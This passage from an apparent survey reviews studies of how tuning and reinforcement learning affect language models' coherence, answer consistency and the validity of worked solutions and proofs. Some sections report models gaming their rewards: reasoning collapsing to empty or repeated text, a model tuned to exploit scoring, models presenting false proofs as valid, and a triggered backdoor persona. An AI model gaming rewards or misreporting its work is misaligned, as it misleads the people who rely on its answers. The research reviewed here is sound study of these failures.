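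More recent ratings come from NVIDIA, which hired about 1,000 people to score responses from 0 to 4 for coherence, correctness, helpfulness and two other qualities. At least three people rated each response. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) compares these scores with those in an earlier NVIDIA dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023), whose responses came from a single, weaker model.

| Rating | Average, 2023 | Average, 2024 | Standard deviation, 2024 | Correlation with helpfulness, 2023 | Correlation with helpfulness, 2024 |
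| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | 3.30 | 3.64 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Correctness | 2.84 | 2.96 | 1.27 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

Raters gave whole numbers, so an average of 3.64 means at least 64% of the coherence ratings were full marks. Wang and colleagues conclude that coherence is no longer a challenge for stronger models. Coherence rose even though the responses were three times as long as before. But the prompts and the rating procedure had also changed, and the models in the 2024 dataset had all been tuned, so these figures don't show how much of the coherence came from tuning.

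The published correlations of coherence and correctness with helpfulness limit the possible correlation between coherence and correctness. If two ratings have correlations a and b with a third, their correlation with each other must lie within √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) of a × b. For the 2024 ratings, that range is 0.18 to 0.76. More coherent responses therefore tended to be more correct, but the tendency could be anything from weak to fairly strong.

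Raters also agreed less about coherence (0.43) than about correctness (0.79), on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One reason is that most responses were about equally coherent, which left few clear differences to agree on. NVIDIA also had to clarify during the project whether a response should be coherent with the earlier turns of a conversation.

When almost every response is coherent, ratings can do little to increase coherence further, because the factor p(1 − p) in the formula for the change in a yes-or-no property is close to zero. Raters then choose between responses mostly for other reasons, as the weaker correlation between coherence and helpfulness suggests.

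### When optimisation goes too far

Training hard on a reward that favours readable text can eventually make the text unreadable. OpenAI's announcement of its summarisation work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, includes summaries of one post at different optimisation strengths. In the post, a 28-year-old man asks whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. In one summary, the question becomes whether it is too late "given I live in San Jose CA". The post does mention San Jose, but living there makes no sense as a reason for being too late. The summary from the strongest optimisation begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and soon becomes incomprehensible.

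Labellers' ratings of the summaries rose under light optimisation, then fell as optimisation increased. At the extreme, people preferred summaries with lower rewards. The penalty for distance from the starting model is meant to prevent this.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested which changes to a text lower a reward model's score. They paired texts with altered versions, and the table shows how often each of two reward models scored the original higher.

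| Alteration | Reward model with 1.3 billion parameters | Reward model with 6.7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swapping the roles of the people in a summary | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| Shuffling the opening three sentences of a text | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Repeating the title of the post twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |

Both reward models detected a change in who did what more reliably than a jumbled sentence order. Some sentences make sense in any order, so a reward model can't be expected to detect every reordering. The larger reward model was also not much better than chance at marking down repetition, which is harder to excuse. A language model trained with it would lose little reward for repeating itself.

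### Links between clauses

In *Instruction tuning modulates discourse biases in language models*, Kankowski, Solstad and colleagues (2025) tested four base models and their tuned versions on German versions of sentences like "Mary fascinated Peter because". People expect this sentence to continue with something about Mary, but if "and so" replaces "because", they expect something about Peter. With "admired" in place of "fascinated", the expectations are reversed.

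Each model wrote 6,080 continuations. For each of 38 verbs, the researchers measured how often the continuation referred to the subject after "because" and after "and so". In people, the two measures correlate at −0.94 across verbs, because when continuations for a verb tend to refer to the subject after one connective, they tend to refer to the object after the other.

| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
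| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.07 | −0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.09 | −0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.08 | −0.74 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | −0.73 | −0.92 |

Tuning made little difference to the smallest model. It moved the 3B and 8B models most of the way to the human pattern. It moved the 12B model almost all the way, but the base version of that model already showed much of the pattern.

A second experiment ended the sentence with a comma, so the model could choose how to continue. People gave an explanation 81% of the time. The base models did so only 15–17% of the time, and often described what else was happening at that moment. Of the tuned models, the smallest gave explanations 12% of the time and the others 41–93%. In most cases the increase was limited to verbs like "admire". Only the 12B model consistently favoured explanations for both types of verb, and it gave them more often than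 people did, at 93%.

Kankowski and colleagues suggest that a model must first learn verb classes in pretraining, and that tuning then strengthens the associated habits. This agrees with the superficial alignment hypothesis and would explain why the smallest model gained so little. Another, simpler cause they suggest is that conversational training data contain more explicit explanations than ordinary text does.

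These experiments measure how closely a model follows human habits, which is not quite the same as coherence. "Mary fascinated Peter, while his brother ignored her" is coherent, but it doesn't count as an explanation. The tuned 8B model used only three kinds of link between clauses, so its text may have become more predictable as well as more human-like. Only the tuned models received an instruction to continue the sentence, so the prompt may account for part of the difference between them and the untuned models. Because Meta tuned the Llama models with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the results can't separate the effects of the two stages.

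### Contradictions between answers

A model may answer the same question differently because the question has several reasonable readings or the choice does not matter, and not because the model is inconsistent. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out both explanations by writing 175 short, clear questions with high stakes or an obviously better answer. One is whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, and another is whether the finder of a lost wallet may keep the cash.

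Each model answered every question 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the 20 answers into groups, separating any two that no one could sincerely hold together. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the inconsistency is

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

and e to the power H is the effective number of positions the model takes. If all 20 answers agree, H is 0 and there is one position. If they split evenly between two positions, the effective number is 2. If 19 agree and one contradicts them, it is about 1.2.

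Sixteen chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic took an average of 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers to a question were compatible for 71% to 94% of the questions.

The researchers then tested versions of GPT-4.1 further fine-tuned on narrow data, mostly following recipes from studies of how misbehaviour spreads. One had learned to write insecure code and another to exploit a task's scoring without doing the work. A third, known as Wolf, had learned harmless personal details that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. Others had learned to make scatological remarks or to answer economics questions with a political slant.

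All these models contradicted themselves more than ordinary chat models did, with H 0.10 to 0.85 higher. The insecure-code model took about 2.4 positions per question. When asked 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 gave one. Wolf was as likely to bring up Hitler when asked "Who am I?" as when asked "Who are you?", so it had not simply adopted a stable persona.

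Inconsistent models didn't always lose other abilities. The insecure-code model's accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 94% to 78%. But Wolf scored 95%, so a developer who used only that test would have missed Wolf's inconsistency.

Graham and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Adding step-by-step reasoning to the training answers lowered H by 0.27 for the insecure-code model, 0.16 for Wolf and 0.33 for the model that exploited scoring. All three still contradicted themselves more than ordinary chat models.
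- Rewriting the economics answers in the tone of an assistant had no clear effect on the main questions, although the resulting models were as stable as ordinary chat models in a smaller test.
- Mixing the economics data with an equal amount of ordinary data restored the original consistency.

The last result is promising, but the researchers tested only the economics models, whose problems were milder than those of the insecure-code model. They also trained a version of Wolf on mostly ordinary data, with the Hitler material appearing only after a trigger. When the trigger was present, this model still confused its own identity with the user's.

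The smaller test had 20 factual questions, such as whether humans lived alongside dinosaurs, each with three framings. The user offers a tip in one framing, for example, and makes a threat in another. The ordinary chat models gave compatible answers across all 60 attempts on at least 17 of the 20 questions. Where answers varied noticeably, most of the variation was between answers to the same wording. The narrowly tuned models were therefore not behaving like sycophantic models, which would respond mainly to cues from the user.

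These results show that narrow fine-tuning can damage consistency, but the study included no base models, so they don't show that ordinary post-training creates consistency. Graham and colleagues also acknowledge that post-training teaches models a settled answer to many of the test questions, which favours the chat models. A model also gets a perfect consistency score if it gives the same wrong answer 20 times.

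The choice of measure can reverse a result. Hägele and colleagues reported in 2026 that larger models are less coherent, meaning that random variation makes up a larger share of their total error. Graham and colleagues calculated that, on this measure, a model that is right eight times out of nine gets the maximum incoherence score of 1, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. This is because, when the most common answer is correct, almost all the remaining error counts as variation, however rare the errors are. When Graham and colleagues reanalysed the data with measures such as how often two answers disagree, the largest model in each of three families was more consistent than the smallest.

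### Training for agreement

Reinforcement learning can also change how reliably a piece of reasoning leads different readers to the same conclusion. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, tested this by giving one model's reasoning to five others, after removing any statement of the answer. On a set of medical calculations, this raised agreement between the models from 25% to as much as 66%, though they sometimes agreed on a wrong answer.

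The researchers then trained two small models on these calculations with RLVR. The table shows the results before and after training.

| Model trained | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the five others using its reasoning | Agreement among the five others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11% → 18% | 30% → 29% | 11% → 39% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12% → 45% | 25% → 44% | 25% → 46% |

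Training Llama and DeepSeek on correct answers made their reasoning much better at leading other models to a shared conclusion, but only Llama's reasoning made those models more accurate. The two models given DeepSeek's reasoning agreed 39% of the time, but their average accuracy was 29%. Two models can't both be right more often than their average accuracy, so they must have agreed on a wrong answer at least 10% of the time.

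People may respond to the same quality. Fifteen researchers in computer science and healthcare rated reasoning from four sources, and their ratings followed agreement between models more closely than accuracy. Four sources are too few to establish this, but the result fits the other evidence that readers notice clarity more easily than mistakes.

A more direct way to train consistency is to reward a model for answering several versions of a question. *CC-LEARN* (Ye, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) starts from questions such as "Are Control Room and Meeting Resistance both documentary films that involve Iraq?" A large model replaces the films, the genre and the country with blanks, then fills the blanks to make five similar questions about other facts. A 7-billion-parameter model must write one short program that answers all six. The program can query a second model for single facts, but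 a penalty discourages sending that model the whole question.

This makes lucky answers less useful. Tossing a coin gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question half the time, but gets at least five out of six right only 11% of the time. The researchers compared a reward for each correct answer with a reward given only if at least four of the six were correct. The table averages the results over five benchmarks.

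| Training | At least 4 of 6 correct | At least 5 of 6 correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 27.3% | 18.2% |
| Fine-tuning on 500 example programs | 28.8% | 19.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, paid per answer | 33.4% | 23.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, paid only for 4 or more | 33.7% | 23.5% |

Reinforcement learning helped, but requiring consistency added less than a percentage point to the average, well within the margin of error. Both versions ran each program on all six questions, so practice with the variants may have mattered more than how it was rewarded. The scores also count only correct answers, so greater consistency can't be separated from greater accuracy. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, every version got five or more of the six questions right in fewer than 8% of cases. Random guessing would have done better, so many of the programs probably failed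 to return a usable answer.

### When nothing rewards the reasoning

A model can become more accurate while its written reasoning deteriorates. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would score higher on a benchmark. A correct prediction earned 3 points, and a wrong one lost 3. Including the markers that enclose reasoning earned another half point, as did writing "Answer:". A correct answer with nothing between the markers therefore earned the full 4 points.

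Partway through training, the model stopped writing reasoning. The researchers added a penalty for responses shorter than 600 characters and strengthened the penalty for distance from the starting model. The model then repeated three or four sentences before its prediction. Yet this training run reached 72.7% accuracy, compared with 25.3% for the original model. Random guessing would score about 25%, because the model had to choose the right idea both before and after the researchers swapped the order.

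To prevent the collapse, they first fine-tuned the model on a small set of explanations taken from research papers. The same reinforcement learning algorithm then produced coherent reasoning and an accuracy of 71.4%. A different algorithm reached the same accuracy, but the reasoning shrank to superficial remarks, such as calling one idea "more recent" when neither description gave a date. A model fine-tuned to give only the answer was the most accurate, at 77.1%. On this task the written reasoning evidently contributed little to accuracy, so rewarding correct answers did little to keep it coherent.

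Tuning most reliably improves the coherence people notice when they read a single answer, provided that optimisation doesn't go too far. In large enough models, it also makes the links between clauses more like those in human writing. Consistency between answers is less secure, since a small amount of narrow fine-tuning can damage it without visible loss of skill. Written reasoning is at risk whenever the reward depends only on what comes after it.

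## Whether the steps follow: worked solutions and proofs

When a model writes out its reasoning, developers can give outcome feedback, which depends only on whether the final answer matches a reference, or process feedback, which depends on whether each step is right. RLVR normally uses outcome feedback, while RLHF gives a single score to the whole response. Fine-tuning on human solutions is closer to process feedback, because the model learns to imitate every step.

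### One solution marked twice

In a table in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) apply their two labelling rules to a model's solution to a school problem. In the problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days.

| Step | Outcome feedback | Process feedback |
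| --- | --- | --- |
| He goes out 3 times a day and uses 2 masks each time, so he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. | right | right |
| He uses 6 masks a day and "there are 2 days in a day", so he uses 6 × 2 = 12. | right | wrong |
| Final answer: 12 | right | wrong |

Outcome feedback gives every step the same label, based on the final answer. For process feedback, a person marks the first major mistake. The steps before the mistake count as right, and the mistake and everything after it count as wrong, including the 12, even though 12 is the correct number.

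The researchers chose this solution as a bad example, and a lenient reader might call its mistake a slip of wording, since both multiplications are correct. Outcome feedback can also penalize correct steps. If the model had ended with 6 × 2 = 14, its correct first step would have been labeled wrong too.

### The first comparison

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, using a base model with 70 billion parameters. They trained some versions of the model to imitate the human solutions in the dataset. They trained others with expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes many solutions, a program keeps the best ones, and the model trains on those before repeating the process. The program selected solutions either for having the right final answer or for getting a high score from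 a reward model.

Each version then wrote 96 solutions to every test problem and submitted one. Without a reward model, it picked at random from the solutions with the most common answer. With a reward model, it used the scores to choose both the answer and the solution. For each version, people checked the steps of 200 submitted solutions with correct final answers to find the trace error rate, the share of such solutions with at least one wrong step.

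| Training | Solution chosen by | Wrong final answers | Trace error rate | Range across raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| Prompted model, then reinforcement on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement on final answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% | 4.6–19.6% |
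| Imitation | Reward model (outcome labels) | 14.8% | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% |
| Imitation | Reward model (step labels) | 14.1% | 3.5% | 0.5–6.5% |
| Prompted model, then reinforcement on final answers | Reward model (outcome labels) | 16.6% | 12.4% | 2.1–22.8% |
| Prompted model, then reinforcement on reward-model scores | Reward model (outcome labels) | 13.8% | 5.5% | 2.6–8.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement on reward-model scores | Reward model (outcome labels) | 12.7% | 3.4% | 0.0–6.8% |
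| Imitation, then reinforcement on reward-model scores | Reward model (step labels) | 12.9% | 3.8% | 0.5–7.1% |

A model trained to imitate human solutions got 22.3% of final answers wrong, and one trained by reinforcing correct answers got 23.5% wrong. Among the solutions with correct answers, 11.4% of the first model's had a wrong step, compared with 19.8% of the second's. The two models would score about the same on a benchmark that checks only final answers.

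The experiment doesn't show that reinforcement on final answers damaged the reasoning. The model with the 19.8% rate started from a base model with five worked examples in its prompt, and the researchers did not measure the base model's trace error before training, though they mention that its early solutions contained many errors. When they applied reinforcement on final answers to the imitating model, its trace error went from 11.4% to 12.1%, a change too small to be meaningful. The results fit a milder conclusion, that rewarding final answers does little to remove bad steps that don't lead to a wrong answer.

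The raters often disagreed. Each reported rate is the midpoint of a range. The lower end counts only solutions that both raters faulted, and the upper end counts those that either faulted. For the imitating model, the range was 4.8% to 18.0%, so the raters agreed on only about a quarter of the solutions that either faulted. With 200 solutions per version, the differences between 3.4%, 3.5% and 3.8% are also less than one solution each, so the experiment can't show which kind of reward model is better for the steps. The effect of having a reward model at all is clearer, since choosing the imitating model's solutions by reward-model score lowered both ends of the range, from 4.8% to 0.6% and from 18.0% to 8.3%.

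That improvement came from picking one solution out of 96 without changing the model's weights, so a user who asks for a single answer would not benefit.

### How outcome labels can teach a reward model about steps

The low trace error with outcome labels is surprising, because the reward model's training label for each step records only whether the solution ended in the correct answer, not whether the step was right. Yet the model's predictions agreed with people's labels for the steps 85% of the time and with outcome labels only 77% of the time.

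For example, suppose that solutions with no mistake so far reach a correct answer 80% of the time, and that solutions with a mistake do so 5% of the time. The best prediction of the outcome is then "right" until the first mistake and "wrong" after it. This rule agrees perfectly with the step labels, but it matches the outcome labels only 80% of the time before a mistake and 95% of the time after one. The reward model could do better on the outcome labels only by predicting how the solution will end, for instance by solving the problem itself. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising correct steps was easier to learn.

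This depends on mistakes usually leading to wrong answers. They do in arithmetic, but the researchers warn that they may not in other domains. If the question is whether an argument is valid, the answer can only be yes or no, so faulty reasoning will often reach the right one. Training on such outcomes would give a reward model a much weaker signal for recognizing valid steps.

### Labelling steps on a large scale

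Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI study, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder set. Their reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution, so one step that is probably wrong can give an otherwise good solution a low score. Ten steps at 98% each score 0.82, but if one of them drops to 10%, the score falls to 0.08.

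The team used the reward model to choose among many solutions from a model based on GPT-4, and the chosen solution had the correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, choosing among 100 solutions per problem gave the correct answer 72.9% of the time with a reward model trained on step labels, 63.8% with one trained on outcome labels, and 61.3% by majority vote. The team had trained the two reward models on different solutions, so it also ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. Step labels again gave better results, whatever the amount of data.

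Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage to the more precise information in step labels. If most solutions to a hard problem are wrong, a reward model learns little from being told that another one is wrong, and more from being told where the mistake is. But all these scores measure final answers, so they show that checking steps helps to find correct answers without showing that the chosen solutions are free of mistakes. The training data also concentrated on convincing solutions with wrong answers, since these must contain a mistake somewhere. Only 14% of the labelled solutions ended in the correct answer, so the data contain few cases like the one about the masks.

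Step labels also assume that people can tell where an argument went wrong. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that a mistake can look reasonable when it appears and become apparent only through its consequences. A proof might begin "we may assume that a is smaller than b", which is harmless if the problem treats a and b alike. If it doesn't, the first step that looks wrong may come half a page later, and a checker that stops there will mark the wrong step.

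### Does RLVR improve the steps?

Expert iteration on final answers is an early relative of today's RLVR. The effect of RLVR on the steps is still hard to measure. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with RLVR on GSM8K. GPT-4o then translated each solution into formal logic and checked it for false premises, misapplied rules, wrong arithmetic and a wrongly formatted answer. The researchers call a solution coherent if it has none of these errors, which is a narrower sense than usual. They report that RLVR improved coherence, most of all on problems that only the trained model got right, where about 85% of its solutions were coherent, compared with 0% of the base model's.

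The base model scored 0% on problems it had failed because the study counts a solution as coherent only if its final answer is correct. Part of the reported gain in coherence is therefore a gain in accuracy. On problems that both models solved, which is a fairer comparison, the trained model still did better, with up to 96% of its solutions coherent.

Even this result depends on a weak judge, GPT-4o, which was right on 57.8% of the solutions that people had labelled. That test set had 100 solutions with no error and 25 with each of the four kinds of error, so always answering "no error" would score 50%. The instructions were also inconsistent, because they list assuming facts that the problem doesn't give as an error, but one of their examples of an error-free solution assumes that a sofa has four legs. They also count a missing step as an error, so a model that learned to show more of its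 working would look more coherent without reasoning any better.

Samineni and colleagues conclude that RLVR improves local coherence without guaranteeing valid solutions. The warning about validity is reasonable, but their experiment can't establish it, because they had no separate measure of validity and didn't measure coherence in solutions with wrong answers.

### Correct answers with invalid proofs

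A wrong step in a school problem usually spoils the answer, but in competition mathematics a model can often guess the answer from small cases and then fail to prove it. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *The Open Proof Corpus*. They collected 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 problems, mostly from high-school olympiads, and had 13 judges mark each proof correct or incorrect. The judges, who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of their country's selection for it, accepted 43% of the proofs.

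The researchers took 112 problems with a definite final answer, kept only the solutions that reached it, and asked the judges whether each proof was valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar final-answer scores, but requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof.

The models seldom admitted that they were stuck. They did so in 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and 109 of those admissions came from o3, the model whose score fell the most when it had to give a valid proof. But o3 still wrote false proofs more often than it admitted failure.

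Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², which gives p ≈ 5%. This error rate is low, but the real one could be higher because both judges may miss the same subtle gap. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so even experts under time pressure accept some invalid proofs.

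*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) found larger gaps between answer and proof scores on harder problems. DeepSeek-R1 answered 60.8% of the short-answer olympiad questions correctly but earned only 3.8% of the points on an advanced set of proofs. GPT-5 scored 65.6% and 20.0%, and a version of Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal level at the IMO scored 80.0% and 65.7%. The two sets used different problems, so the gaps reflect differences between the problems as well as the difficulty of writing proofs. Gemini's proof score does show that a model of that time could earn most of the points on the advanced set.

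### Automatic graders and polished mistakes

Expert judges are slow and expensive, so developers want models to grade proofs instead. Dekoninck and colleagues tested this on 292 proofs from their corpus. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time, close to the rate at which two people agreed with each other. GPT-4.1 agreed 61.4% of the time, which is worse than rejecting every proof. That would have scored 64%, because only 36% of the proofs were correct. Three of the four models tested on their own proofs graded them less accurately than proofs by other models, which is a problem for any system that checks its own work.

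In training, the kind of error a grader makes matters as much as the number of errors. Rejecting some good proofs slows learning, but accepting bad proofs rewards the model for writing more of them.

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) found that model graders were too generous to weak proofs. Experts scored 435 proofs by three models on the 0-to-7 olympiad scale. When o3 graded the same proofs without a reference solution or marking scheme, it overscored the proofs that experts had given 0 to 2 by an average of 1.7 points. Given both, its average bias over all the proofs fell from 0.92 points to almost zero.

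The researchers then combined five such gradings by o3 into a grader called ProofGrader. When it picked one of 16 attempts at each of 29 problems, the chosen proofs averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for a grader that only judged proofs correct or incorrect and 4.62 for the best proofs available. When ProofGrader gave too much credit, it was often because a proof followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even though a central claim was false. It gave too little credit about as often, for example by requiring justification for trivial steps.

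Writing a marking scheme usually requires someone to have solved the problem already, and models that grade with one can still pass proofs that experts fail. In *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading five models' proofs for 272 university-level problems. They passed 67.7% of the proofs. Seven models, one of which had written some of the proofs, graded the same proofs using an expert-refined marking scheme for each problem. The strongest grader, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%.

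Overall pass rates can hide such errors. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, closer to the experts' 67.7% than any other grader. But it failed 12.3% of the proofs the experts passed, and passed 39.6% of those they failed. Out of every 1,000 proofs, it would pass 594 of the 677 good ones and 128 of the 323 flawed ones, or 722 in all. Its two kinds of error largely cancelled, like the two wrong multiplications in the pen problem.

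By the same arithmetic, 27% of the proofs that Llama 4 Maverick passed were flawed, compared with 32% of all the proofs, so its approval carried very little information. Of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed, 17% were flawed.

Many of the flawed proofs were nearly right. Some confused uniform with pointwise convergence, two properties with similar definitions but different consequences. In one case, the claim covered all graphs (networks of points and lines), but models assumed without saying so that the graph was finite. Such a proof looks valid unless the reader checks whether the assumption was allowed.

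Gonzalez and colleagues suspected that graders were rewarding proofs for their appearance. Two graders, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max, gave higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, but the correlations were only about 0.16 and 0.17, so typesetting accounts for less than 3% of the variation in their scores. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such correlation and still passed more than a third of the flawed proofs, so formatting can't be the main reason flawed proofs pass. A stricter marking scheme, which penalised advanced theorems used without proof, didn't bring GPT-5.2 Pro's grades closer to the experts'. But the experts had used the more permissive scheme, so a grader that followed the strict one would have agreed with them less.

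### Training against a proof grader

A model trained against such a grader may learn to write flawed proofs that the grader accepts. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried to avoid this by improving the grader and the prover in turn. They wanted a grader that needs no reference solution, because open problems have none.

Experts first scored proofs of olympiad-style problems 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if fundamentally flawed. A model, the verifier, was then trained to list the flaws in a proof and predict the expert's score. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the expert's score and s′ the verifier's prediction.

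Under this reward, the verifier could earn full marks by giving a bad proof a 0 for a made-up reason. Its output would then have a correct final answer and invalid reasoning, like the solution about the masks. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the problems the verifier listed were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as judged by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before.

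They then trained a model to write proofs. When they first asked it to assess its own work, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The training reward therefore covered both the proof and the model's assessment of it:

reward = 0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score) × (quality of the self-assessment)

The same formula gives the accuracy of the self-score and the verifier's reward. The table shows the results if the quality is 1 whenever the model scores itself accurately.

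| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | at most 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

When a model can't find a proof, reporting the failure is better than presenting a flawed proof as valid, though the models in the Open Proof Corpus had little incentive to report failure. Finding and repairing the flaw before submitting the proof is better still.

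As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training data. The team had it examine each new proof many times. If several reports agreed on a low score and the meta-verifier confirmed the reported problems, the proof received that score. If no report contained a confirmed problem, the proof received a score of 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labels.

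On the hardest problems, the finished model kept a pool of proofs and refined them for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed 64 checks. Experts then graded the best proof for each problem. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. Because these grades came from people rather than the verifier, they are good evidence that training can improve the validity of proofs when the reward tracks validity.

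However, repeated checking only helps with flaws that the verifier sometimes notices. If it notices a certain flaw just 5% of the time, a proof with that flaw has less than a 4% chance of passing 64 independent checks. But a proof with a flaw the verifier never notices would pass every check and be automatically labeled correct, and the next verifier would be trained to accept such proofs.

### Checking proofs by machine

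Formal proof checking removes the need for a grader's judgement. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. Confident wording and elegant structure do not affect the result. A proof that the kernel accepts is valid, provided the kernel itself has no faults.

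The kernel doesn't check whether the code expresses the theorem the author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that every perfect number is even, which is an open question, and by mistake defines a perfect number as one that is smaller than itself. No such number exists, so Lean would accept a short proof that they are all even. The proof would be valid for the same reason as the argument about the shop that both opens and never opens on Sundays, and just as useless. A person still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but not the proof.

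In 2025, models could solve far fewer problems with this certainty than in ordinary language. Dekoninck and colleagues report that the best model for writing formal proofs solved less than 19% of PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote valid proofs in ordinary language for almost 83% of a sample of them. By September 2026, however, mathematicians no longer needed to write Lean code themselves because AI could do it, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), which adds that Anthropic had just formalised the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and that this drew little attention. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) reports that mathematicians working with AI tools have also formalised the proofs that won Maryna Viazovska a Fields Medal.

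### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

AI systems now prove new theorems as well as formalising old ones. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes asking a research version of Anthropic's model Claude to attempt it. Claude failed, but it improved a known lower bound on the share of zeros that obey the hypothesis. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof the next day.

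Nobody could have read 17 million lines in a day. Instead, the community followed four checks that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had proposed on his blog eight days before the announcement. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how each one went:

- The statement has to be the right one. Alpöge had proved the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which Lean experts and number theorists had examined many times.
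- The code has to compile in full. This takes about 100 gigabytes of memory, and dozens of people reported that they had done it and obtained identical proof files.
- Nothing may have changed along the way. An altered definition or an extra axiom hidden in the code could make a false proof pass, so the community restated the hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that the proof was of that statement.
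- The kernel has to be reliable. Lean's official kernel had once contained a fault that could have let a false proof through, which its developers repaired within four hours of finding it. Several independently written kernels therefore checked the exported proof, and one of them took less than 28 minutes to accept all 61.6 gigabytes of it.

Only the first of these checks requires understanding the mathematics, and it concerns a definition that people had settled long before Claude wrote the proof. This made the hypothesis a good candidate for machine checking. A claim in a new area might need hundreds of new definitions, and someone would have to compare each with its intended meaning.

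The proof is certainly valid but almost unreadable, unlike the flawed proofs in QEDBench, which were often easy to read. On 25 November, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted that the proof still had no complete explanation for human readers. In September, Computational Complexity had described researchers working in the same order, using Lean to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form that others could understand.

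The certificate also applies only to the code. If a model summarises a formal proof in English, the kernel doesn't check the summary, which can contain a false step even when the proof is valid. Most answers that people request from a model have no formal version, so readers have to trust the model's steps or check them themselves.

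## Judging validity when the conclusion is believable

Anyone who checks an argument by reading it has to ignore whether the conclusion is true, and people find this hard. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, illustrate the problem with a pair of arguments like these:

- All zint are thade. Some thade are snaff. So some zint are snaff.
- All diamonds are gems. Some gems are transparent. So some diamonds are transparent.

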